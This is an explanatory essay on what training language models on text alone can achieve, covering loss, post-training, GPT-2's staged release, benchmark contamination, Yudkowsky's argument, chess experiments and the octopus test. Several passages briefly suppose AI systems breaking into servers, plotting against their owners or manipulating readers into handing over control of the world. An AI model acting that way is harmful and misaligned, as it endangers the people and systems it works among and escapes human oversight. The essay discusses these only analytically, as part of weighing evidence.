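# What training on text alone can and cannot make a language model capable of

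## Text-only training, and what a claim about it must show

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and their competitors all begin this way, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some argue that a machine that learned to predict human writing well enough would already have dangerous abilities, or even a drive to gain influence. Others argue that no amount of text can produce human-level intelligence, because the model learns only from a record of the world, without direct experience of it.

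Both camps make claims about text-only training, which means training a model solely to predict written text, with no images, rewards, human ratings or actions in the world. Hardly anyone uses such a model today. Current products also went through several other kinds of training, so their successes and failures are weak evidence about what text alone can do until someone works out which part of the training was responsible.

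### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has from millions to more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which have random values before training. During training, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of real text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program computes a penalty from the probability given to the token that actually came next, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The true token is then added to the input, even if the model gave another token a higher probability, and the model predicts the one after it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already includes the token to be predicted.

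The penalty is called the loss. It is the average, over all N tokens of a text, of minus log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(true token | the tokens before it)

Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/4. The losses on these tokens are 1 bit and 2 bits, so the average loss is 1.5 bits per token. A token given probability 1 has a loss of zero, while one given probability 1/1024 has a loss of 10 bits, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. In the example it is about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Many developers use natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026),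 but that changes only the unit of the loss.

The word "bit" is meant literally. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, points out that minus log₂ p is also the number of bits needed to store a token for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Greene tested this with Qwen3, a family of downloadable models, on news articles that appeared a year after the models did. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard compression program gzip reduced the news to 3.03, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.80, and a model with 14 billion parameters to 0.60. (These figures leave out the size of the models, and even the smallest takes up 600 megabytes, compared with one megabyte of news.) A program that had only memorised its training text could not compress later articles this well, so the models must have learned regularities that carry over to new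 text.

The loss does not show which regularities the model has learned. It is an average over whatever text the tester chose. It also depends on how the software cuts words into tokens, which is why van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, prefer bits per byte for comparing different models. No one has a reliable table that converts a given loss into a list of abilities.

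### From base model to product

This first and largest phase is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. Even SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, was pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. A base model continues the document it is given. If that document is an exam question, the model may answer it and then write another question, because exam papers usually contain several questions in a row.

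Everything after that is post-training. Developers usually start by assembling instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses token by token. It is still predicting text, as before, so on a strict reading it is still text-only. But larger models now write many of the examples, as van Duijn and colleagues describe, and those models have usually had other kinds of training. A model trained on their text can pick up the results of that training without going through it.

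Text-only training ends at the latest when training on human ratings begins. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to score higher with the second model. From then on, the language model writes its own answers and receives a score for each whole answer, with no human text to supply the correct continuation.

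Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards moves further from the written record. It replaces the model of human preferences with a program that checks the result, by matching a mathematical answer or by running code, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. In one common version, the language model makes several attempts at a problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls this the method of choice for drawing out reasoning, and describes its spread to tasks without an exact answer, where a grader uses a written rubric.

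Developers can add images and sound late in training, or mix them into pretraining by cutting pictures into patches and treating the patches much like tokens. A model pretrained on such a mix was never text-only. People call both kinds "language models", so you can't tell from the name whether a model was pretrained on text alone.

Finally, the harness is the ordinary software around a model that turns it into an agent. It builds the prompts, passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser, feeds the results back and starts the next round. It can do all this without changing the model's parameters.

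None of the strongest models of late 2026 was trained on text alone. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, work for hours on one assignment and direct teams of subordinate agents. A tester quoted by Willison (2026) found that Astra directed such teams "pretty well". According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have also begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

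Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a language model's ability still comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large corpus, and that other training methods are "mostly harnessing" the resulting intelligence. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not capture whatever reinforcement learning contributes. The figures he used, listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

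Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), found a more even split in a wider sample of 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress over those 18 months came from something other than better prediction of text. This doesn't mean that half of the models' ability did, because reinforcement learning started from a base model that already had a lot of knowledge, and nobody has measured what it would achieve without one. Pretraining's share of progress may also be growing again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026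 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### Two meanings of "text-only"

"Text-only" can describe the source of a model's knowledge, which is human writing, or the medium the model works in, which is reading and writing symbols. People often argue about different claims without realizing it because they mix up these two meanings.

Take a model that practises programming under checkable rewards and has never processed a picture. Its medium is purely text. Its source is wider than that, because each time the checker runs a piece of code, the verdict depends on what the computer did, and no author had written that verdict down. With enough practice the model may arrive at methods that appear nowhere in its corpus. (The separation is not perfectly clean. People wrote the problems, and usually the checking program too, so some human knowledge comes in with the rewards.)

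Suppose a critic claims that a model which learns from human writing can never get beyond what the writers knew, and someone answers with a new theorem that a reward-trained model proved. The theorem does not refute the claim, because the model also learned from the rewards. It would come close to refuting the claim that a mere manipulator of symbols cannot do real mathematics, because that claim is about the medium the model works in rather than the source it learns from.

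Warnings about danger have the same problem. If an agent trained with reinforcement learning and given tools breaks into a server, that is good evidence about such agents. Anyone who cites it as evidence that learning to predict text produces dangerous behaviour must also show that the base model would have done something similar, or that the later training only revealed what the model had already learned in pretraining.

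### GPT-2 and three kinds of claim

GPT-2 is the clearest early case of a text-only model that worried its makers. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, with no later training stage. GPT-2 could write coherently for a page or more and, with no training for these tasks, could answer some questions, summarise and translate a little. It also made factual mistakes, such as writing about fires burning under water. OpenAI listed possible abuses (misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing) and withheld the full model, publishing one less than a tenth of its size.

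Some researchers saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI then released larger versions in steps, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes, and published the full model in November 2019.

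The episode is useful because it pulls apart three kinds of claim that people tend to make in one breath.

A claim about capability concerns what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well, so one genuine demonstration can settle it. By November 2019 OpenAI had several. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a version a quarter of the size. A group at the Middlebury Institute had trained copies of GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist ideologies, and the copies generated propaganda for each. That extra training was also text prediction, so in this case training on text alone produced the worrying ability.

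A claim about outcomes requires evidence that the model would change what happens in the world. Showing that it can write a credible paragraph is not enough, because propagandists can already write or hire people who can. The evidence must show uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model's help than the same person does without it. It must also show that people with bad intentions would actually use the model. OpenAI's considerations for its intermediate release in May 2019 were mostly of this sort: how easily various users could get coherent text out of the model, how much human work the process still needed, how soon others would build an equivalent, and whether anyone was using it in the real world. Nine months after the first announcement, the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no instances of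 either, though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

The warning about capability held up, but the feared outcome did not appear in that period. Its absence is weaker evidence against the warning than it looks, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those months, and it is not evidence about larger models.

The third kind of claim concerns propensity, or what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI made no such claim about GPT-2; every harm it listed depended on a person who intended it. Such a claim is hard even to formulate for a base model. The announcement called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it took on the style and content of whatever text it was given. If a model like that produces a page in which a machine plots against its owners, that shows only that it can write such a page. To show a tendency, researchers need to give the model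 real alternatives, test many different wordings, count how often the behaviour appears, and have some assurance that the prompt did not invite it. The argument that AI systems could take lasting control over people needs evidence for all three kinds of claim.

### How a test can mislead

Even the simplest of these claims, that a model can or cannot do something, is easy to get wrong.

When a model fails a test, the cause is often how it was tested. Even reordering the words of a prompt can change the answer, as van Duijn and colleagues note. GPT-2 could answer questions and summarise text only after its makers had found the right prompts. They also needed a few tries to get a good sample, and on familiar topics roughly half the samples were reasonable. Someone who asked one bare question and read one reply would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Researchers call bringing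 out an ability elicitation. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt often helps a lot, because the model then has a pattern to continue. Testers can also allow several attempts per problem, train the model briefly on the task, or give it tools.

This defence must have a limit, or no failure would ever count against any model. A claim that something is impossible deserves more weight each time a serious attempt to elicit it fails, and still more if someone can explain why those attempts had to fail. Elicitation can also go too far, because a prompt that gives the model too much help in reaching the answer tests the prompt writer's ability rather than the model's.

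A model's success on a test can mislead if its training data was contaminated, meaning that the data included the test's answers or, for a model that is supposed to know nothing after a certain date, information from after that date. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens: web scrapers copy the test's files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions, and some developers add them to the training data on purpose to climb the rankings. Filters that search for identical strings miss paraphrases and translations.

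*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports rare direct evidence that a model had memorized test questions. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question at a time, then let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, solved a problem from the programming test HumanEval and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions, including the original's misprint "examble". Over many such runs, it recited 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers marked every recited item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

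The corrected score is also an imperfect measure of the model's ability. It understates that ability wherever the model could have solved a problem it had also memorised, and overstates it wherever the model had seen a paraphrase that exact matching could not detect. Still, the gap between ERNIE and DeepSeek is too large to ignore, and all four models are base models, the kind that anyone studying text-only training would start from.

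*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that contamination can rarely be ruled out, and that this weakens every inference from a score to a capability. That seems right for old public tests. But testers can write new questions after a model's training has ended, keep their questions private, or alter familiar ones and see whether scores change. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a trial of finished agents on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both kept about four-fifths of their original scores, and the drop may be due partly to lost familiarity and partly to the altered tasks being harder.

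## Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text has no human ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argued in 2023 that training a language model on human writing does not limit it to the intelligence of the writers. Training rewards the model for predicting the writing, and predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it. He was replying to people who doubt that language models can go far, who often reason that a program trained to imitate human writing will at best become as smart as the writers.

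Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list on the internet in which every line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The author of the line "8633, 89, 97" could start with 89 and 97 and multiply them. The model reads from left to right, so it gets 8633 first and must give 89 a high probability before 89 appears. The only dependable way to do that is to factor 8633, for instance by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 89. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but factoring the product is so slow that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty. A perfect predictor of such a list would therefore have an ability that the list's author lacked.

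Yudkowsky's more ordinary examples also show how predicting text can be harder than writing it. Scientists writing up an experiment record what happened, but a model predicting the results section has to work out what would happen. A lyricist may spend an hour on a verse, while the model gets the same small amount of computation for each token. People can make mistakes without any skill, but predicting which mistake a person will make requires knowing both the person and the subject. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

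Yudkowsky concluded that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that a system that solved the task would probably not think the way humans do. He did not say that existing models had come close to solving it, and he thought GPT-4, the best model of the time, was still not as smart as a human in many ways.

Another writer on the same internet forums had already gone further and argued that text prediction can scale to superintelligence. The writer reasoned that text reflects the world. "Dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. On this view, a model that predicts text well has learned such regularities, and with them part of the world that produced them. The written record includes log files, measurements and experimental reports as well as conversation, so a model that predicted all of it perfectly would learn at least everything humanity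 has written down. It would also have to learn whatever produced that text, including connections that no reader has noticed.

That writer also listed some weak points. Much practical knowledge has never been written down, and the text we have may fit several worlds equally well, so even perfect prediction might not show which one is ours. A high ceiling in principle also does not mean that any real model will get near it.

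### What the loss rewards

The critics who replied to Yudkowsky mostly accepted that the task has no human ceiling, but objected that very little follows from this about any actual model. One of them pointed out that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report, and that this task has no ceiling either. Someone analysing data from a particle collider, for example, is predicting the outcomes of enormous numbers of collisions. People would also profit from predicting lottery numbers, but it doesn't follow that they can. What a learner can learn to do depends on how much data and computation it has and how it is built.

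Yudkowsky's defenders answered that his claim was about the direction in which training pushes a model. Better predictions still lower the loss of a model that has reached human level, so training keeps pushing it to improve. That is correct, but the push can be extremely weak, as arithmetic on the prime list shows.

Suppose a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 1,000 lines like the one above, each with two primes of 100 digits. A model that cannot factor can do little better than guess the digits, and every guessed digit costs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. That makes roughly 664 bits per line and 664,000 bits for the whole list. If the model learned to factor perfectly, its average loss would fall by

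664,000 / 10,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000007 bits per token

If the model instead gets slightly better at placing commas, and gains a thousandth of a bit on one token in every hundred, its average loss falls by 0.00001 bits, about 150 times as much. A model with limited capacity therefore reduces its loss more by using that capacity to place commas.

There are two further obstacles. The first is that training changes the parameters in small steps, each of which has to improve the predictions a little, and half of a factoring method predicts the digits no better than no method at all. The second is that if the list appears more than once in the training text, the model can memorise it, which is easier than learning to factor. All 1,000 answers take up about 83 kilobytes. Memorising them would lower the loss on the training text but would not help the model predict a new line.

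One person who replied to Yudkowsky had seen something like this in practice. Yudkowsky had also mentioned hashes, which are codes that a computer can easily calculate from a word but cannot easily turn back into it. When this person asked a GPT model to calculate one, the easy direction, it wrote a string with the right length and the right kind of characters that was otherwise nonsense. A model learns the format of a hash quickly because it is simple and appears in every example. The calculation is long, and learning it improves predictions only on those few tokens.

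A language model might well be able to factor a large number even if its pretraining loss doesn't reflect that ability. When it writes freely, it can fill pages with intermediate steps, as a person would, but it can't do so in pretraining, where it must predict the given text with a fixed number of operations per token. According to the list of claims from Pachocki's post in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), reasoning in written steps does not reduce the perplexity a model achieves.

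This doesn't put a ceiling at human level, because it applies to skills that help only on rare tokens, and many skills help in nearly all text. For example, keeping track of what each person in a story knows improves predictions in novels, court records and email threads, and getting better at it can still lower the loss after the model is as good at it as a person. Language models passed individual humans in breadth long ago, since nobody could predict the next word in so many languages and professions.

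But a better predictor does not necessarily write better text. If a base model is given the first half of a mediocre essay, the best prediction for the second half is equally mediocre, however much the model might know about the subject. One critic argued that the same reasoning applies to dangerous text. Writing that manipulated its readers into handing over control of the world would be a prediction error, because no author in the corpus writes like that. This is somewhat reassuring about a pure predictor continuing ordinary documents, but much less so once somebody uses a prompt or further training to try to get the model's best work instead of its most typical work.

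### Learning chess from weaker players

Chess players have ratings, so chess can be used to test whether a text predictor can outdo the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models of 50 million parameters on games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The full collection has about a billion games. The models received each game only as a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", with the result at the end, and learned to predict the next character. They were trained on no other text and were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings, so this was text-only training in a very strict sense.

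The researchers made three versions, which learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each version played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths that the researchers had rated beforehand at about 1552, 1842 and 2142. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

The model that learned from players rated at most 1000 and the one that learned from players rated at most 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

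The gains depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks at random in proportion to those probabilities. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. The models beat their teachers at a temperature of 0.001.

Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite blunder, different for each player. A model that predicts them perfectly, without knowing which one is playing, gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At a temperature of 1, the model blunders as often as they do, but near 0 it plays the best move almost every time. Because the players share the good move but not their blunders, choosing the most likely move amounts to a majority vote that removes their individual errors.

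Zhang and colleagues also proved a version of this for an idealised case, in which each position goes to a randomly chosen player and the model learns the resulting mixture perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is the average of the players' scores, so it cannot be higher than the best player's. At a low temperature, the model can outscore the best player. The proof covers a single good player who sometimes moves at random, and several players each strong in a different kind of position and hopeless elsewhere. In the experiment, most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, presumably the ones where a blunder decides the game. The researchers found that the effect needs variety among the players, and they link the third model's failure to a lack of it.

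This result disproves the simplest impossibility claim, that a model trained on people's text cannot do better than the best of them. It gives much less support to Yudkowsky's idea that a predictor has to become smarter than its sources. If all the players fall for the same trap, a model that follows their majority vote will too, and it will give almost no probability to a brilliant move that none of them would consider. At best, voting produces a player who always makes the crowd's favourite move, and in this experiment that player was still slightly weaker than the weakest version of Stockfish it faced. The same limit would apply in science, where a correct new theory starts out as a view that hardly anyone holds. A model might find such a theory another way, such as by combining facts that no single author knew together, but the chess experiment did not test that.

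### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

If training keeps making a model more capable, it matters whether people can predict its new abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which it seemed they could not. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models over a wide range of sizes scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but scores rose sharply in larger models.

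The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully right |
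|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When only fully correct answers count, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 80% seems to be learning almost nothing, but the next 15 points raise its score from 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement looked much less sudden. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

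A reader might object that this doesn't prove sudden abilities are an illusion, because in many real tasks, as the table shows, a nearly correct result is useless.

 

One wrong character can stop a program from running and will make a password fail, so the jump from 11% to 60% is real for someone worried about misuse. The rescoring offers a chance of a warning, provided that somebody is measuring the accuracy per token while it still looks harmless.

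The same multiplication underlies an objection to Yudkowsky's argument. When a model writes a long text, it reads its own earlier tokens as if a person had written them. If it wrongly writes that a player has captured the queen, it continues as though the queen were gone, and one mistake leads to the next. Even if each token has a 99% chance of being right, a text of 100 tokens has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. But the formula assumes that mistakes cannot be repaired, and a writer who notices one can go back and correct it. Current models work for hours on one task, which they could not do if errors only accumulated, though that does not show how well a base model would cope.

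### How much text is left

An argument about what happens in the limit assumes that the text never runs out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2022 that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 it revised that forecast and estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends at the time continued, the largest training runs would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The small model SmolLM3 was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, about 4% of the central estimate.

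Developers can get more out of the same stock by choosing better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known model-building recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over those years, better text cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The text improved through broader collection and better extraction and filtering.

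These were small training runs, and the ten tests behind the scores were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice, so the ratio may be different for the largest models. The experiment also measured savings in computation, which are not the same as savings in text. Still, it suggests that a count of tokens is a poor guide to when progress will stop. How much a better learner could get out of each page is unknown. (Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence could come up with general relativity after three frames of film of a falling apple.)

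### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell as the supposed shortage approached. Its record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since got below 0.8. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability models gave the correct next token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4, and to 47% at a loss of 0.76.

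Most of that fall is recent. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. The factor depends on how the lines are drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

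The figures do not show that pretraining will keep improving at this speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by a little under 0.06 a year on average, far more slowly than in 2026. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier progress had been steadier, which fits gw's explanation well.

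Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its software splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress between the two models and make the later fall look steeper. The sample is also small, as OpenAI admits, and consists of code, which developers have increasingly emphasised in training. The use of code may matter less than it seems, since Ivanov got much the same results for open models with code, web pages and miscellaneous text.

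Even with these doubts, the record is evidence against the prediction that a shortage of text would have stopped pretraining by now. It is weaker evidence that human text alone can make models much more capable, because a model with a lower loss on code may have been trained partly on text written by reward-trained models.

### What a lower loss says about danger

Kaplan criticizes loss as a basis for limits but calls it an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity skills can do harm, so a sharp fall in loss is a reason to test a model more carefully.

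A model's loss does not predict which abilities testers will find. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That drop would take around half a year at the pace of 2026, or about three years at the earlier pace. But people noticed the link between 0.76 and mathematics only afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published the record, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. This counts against his opponents, who had no basis for saying that a given ability was out of reach, and equally against confident forecasts that the next drop in loss will bring a particular danger.

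Other models besides GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses but different abilities. According to oaoage, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. In principle, a model's loss can be completely unrelated to its ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet there is no limit to how capable it could otherwise be.

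METR encountered the same gap when two broad indices of capability showed no bend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work something out, and that this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. Techkoll describes their note as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports.

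This matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for open models carry over to the leading companies. Lorica reports Anthropic's worry that companies under such a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

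A cap on loss could also miss an important new ability, because loss is an average and can hide a large improvement on a few tokens. Whether a model can break into a computer may depend on the handful of tokens in a long piece of code that exploit the flaw. A model could become much better at those tokens while its loss over a whole codebase barely changed, just as it could learn to factor large numbers and improve its loss by only 0.00000007 bits. To measure the ability to break in, testers have to give the model a computer to attack.

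## The octopus test: how much meaning text carries

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a good enough predictor can work back from text to the world that produced it. Three years earlier, two computational linguists had argued that this is impossible for the most important part, which is what the words mean. According to Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, no program can learn what language means if linguistic form is all it ever gets to study. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

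They made the case with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

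The octopus handles small talk well, because a friendly reply only has to fit the messages before it. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it notices that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails. B often replied to those with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help her, because it would have to know what sticks and bears are.

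The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (sounds, marks or bytes) and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn that relation.

Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They allow that it may learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, such as which words are similar. Their argument is limited to systems that have only ever predicted text. It does not cover a model that has learned from photographs or from signals about whether a conversation succeeded, so it does not apply to today's products.

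The first premise is a definition, so no experiment could refute it. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried GPT-2 on the bear example, and one answer it produced was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they had it continue "Three plus five equals", it produced seven, six, ten and five. They argued that no pure language model could do such arithmetic, but the largest GPT-3 model, trained only on text, could add three-digit numbers.

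Current models often give plausible answers to questions like the catapult one, too, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The octopus's failure was therefore a poor guide to models trained on much of the internet, though their answers don't show that the octopus itself would have succeeded. Those models have usually had post-training and have read about catapults, whereas the octopus had only overheard two people chatting.

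Bender and Koller named one result that would seem to contradict them. Some programs learn to translate by training on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. If these programs became as accurate as those trained on real translations, they wrote, this would seem to show that form is enough. But they added that one could also conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who draws the second conclusion each time a model succeeds at something is no longer predicting what models can do.

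### The dictionary and the postage stamp

The octopus test descends from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Suppose someone tried to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each string of shapes they looked up would lead only to other strings of shapes, never to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or intentions they are about. Harnad was worried about the AI programs of the time, which handled symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the problem had a solution.

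In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject Bender and Koller's first premise. They argue that many terms have meaning without referring to any object. "Justice" doesn't refer to an object, and San Francisco has no king, but people can still work out that a king of San Francisco would probably live in the Presidio.

Their best example is the postage stamp. Most people would picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or consist of a scent that intelligent ants recognise. People can recognise each of these as a stamp without having considered them all in advance, because they know that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to "payment", "letter"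 and "delivery". When credit cards came along, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

A model can learn relations of this kind from text. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can try to infer the concepts from the writing, much as astronomers worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Experiments are needed to show whether this succeeds, and Piantadosi and Hill consider the evidence promising but partial.

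They don't claim that meaning consists only of relations. They grant that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like, but deny that this makes the rest worthless. People used the word "water" for thousands of years without knowing that water is H₂O, and learning the formula enriched a concept that already had a meaning.

This seems to me the right way to treat the catapult, too.

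Someone who knows that coconuts are heavy, that ropes stretch and that bent branches spring back can improve the design without having seen a coconut. But that person can't pick the coconut out of a pile of fruit, at least until someone points to one.

### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters but argue that a language model can have it. They use "reference" to mean that something inside the system is about a thing in the world, whether or not a human interprets it that way. Their 2026 summary of the argument gives two conditions for this. The internal state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have kept that state because carrying the information was useful.

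Text can satisfy the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. The connection to the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities, which they know only from books and diagrams.

The second condition is harder for a base model to meet, since its training rewards it for predicting text, not for being right about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training in their argument. If developers train a model to give accurate answers, the training keeps the internal states that help it get the facts right. They are more tentative about text prediction alone, which they think may be enough in narrow, rule-bound domains such as board games, where a model predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board.

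A body is neither necessary nor sufficient on this account. If engineers attach a language model to a robot but a separate program controls all the movement, the model learns nothing from that movement. The model does learn from movement if training rewards it for acting successfully on what the robot's cameras show, as with some recent robot models.

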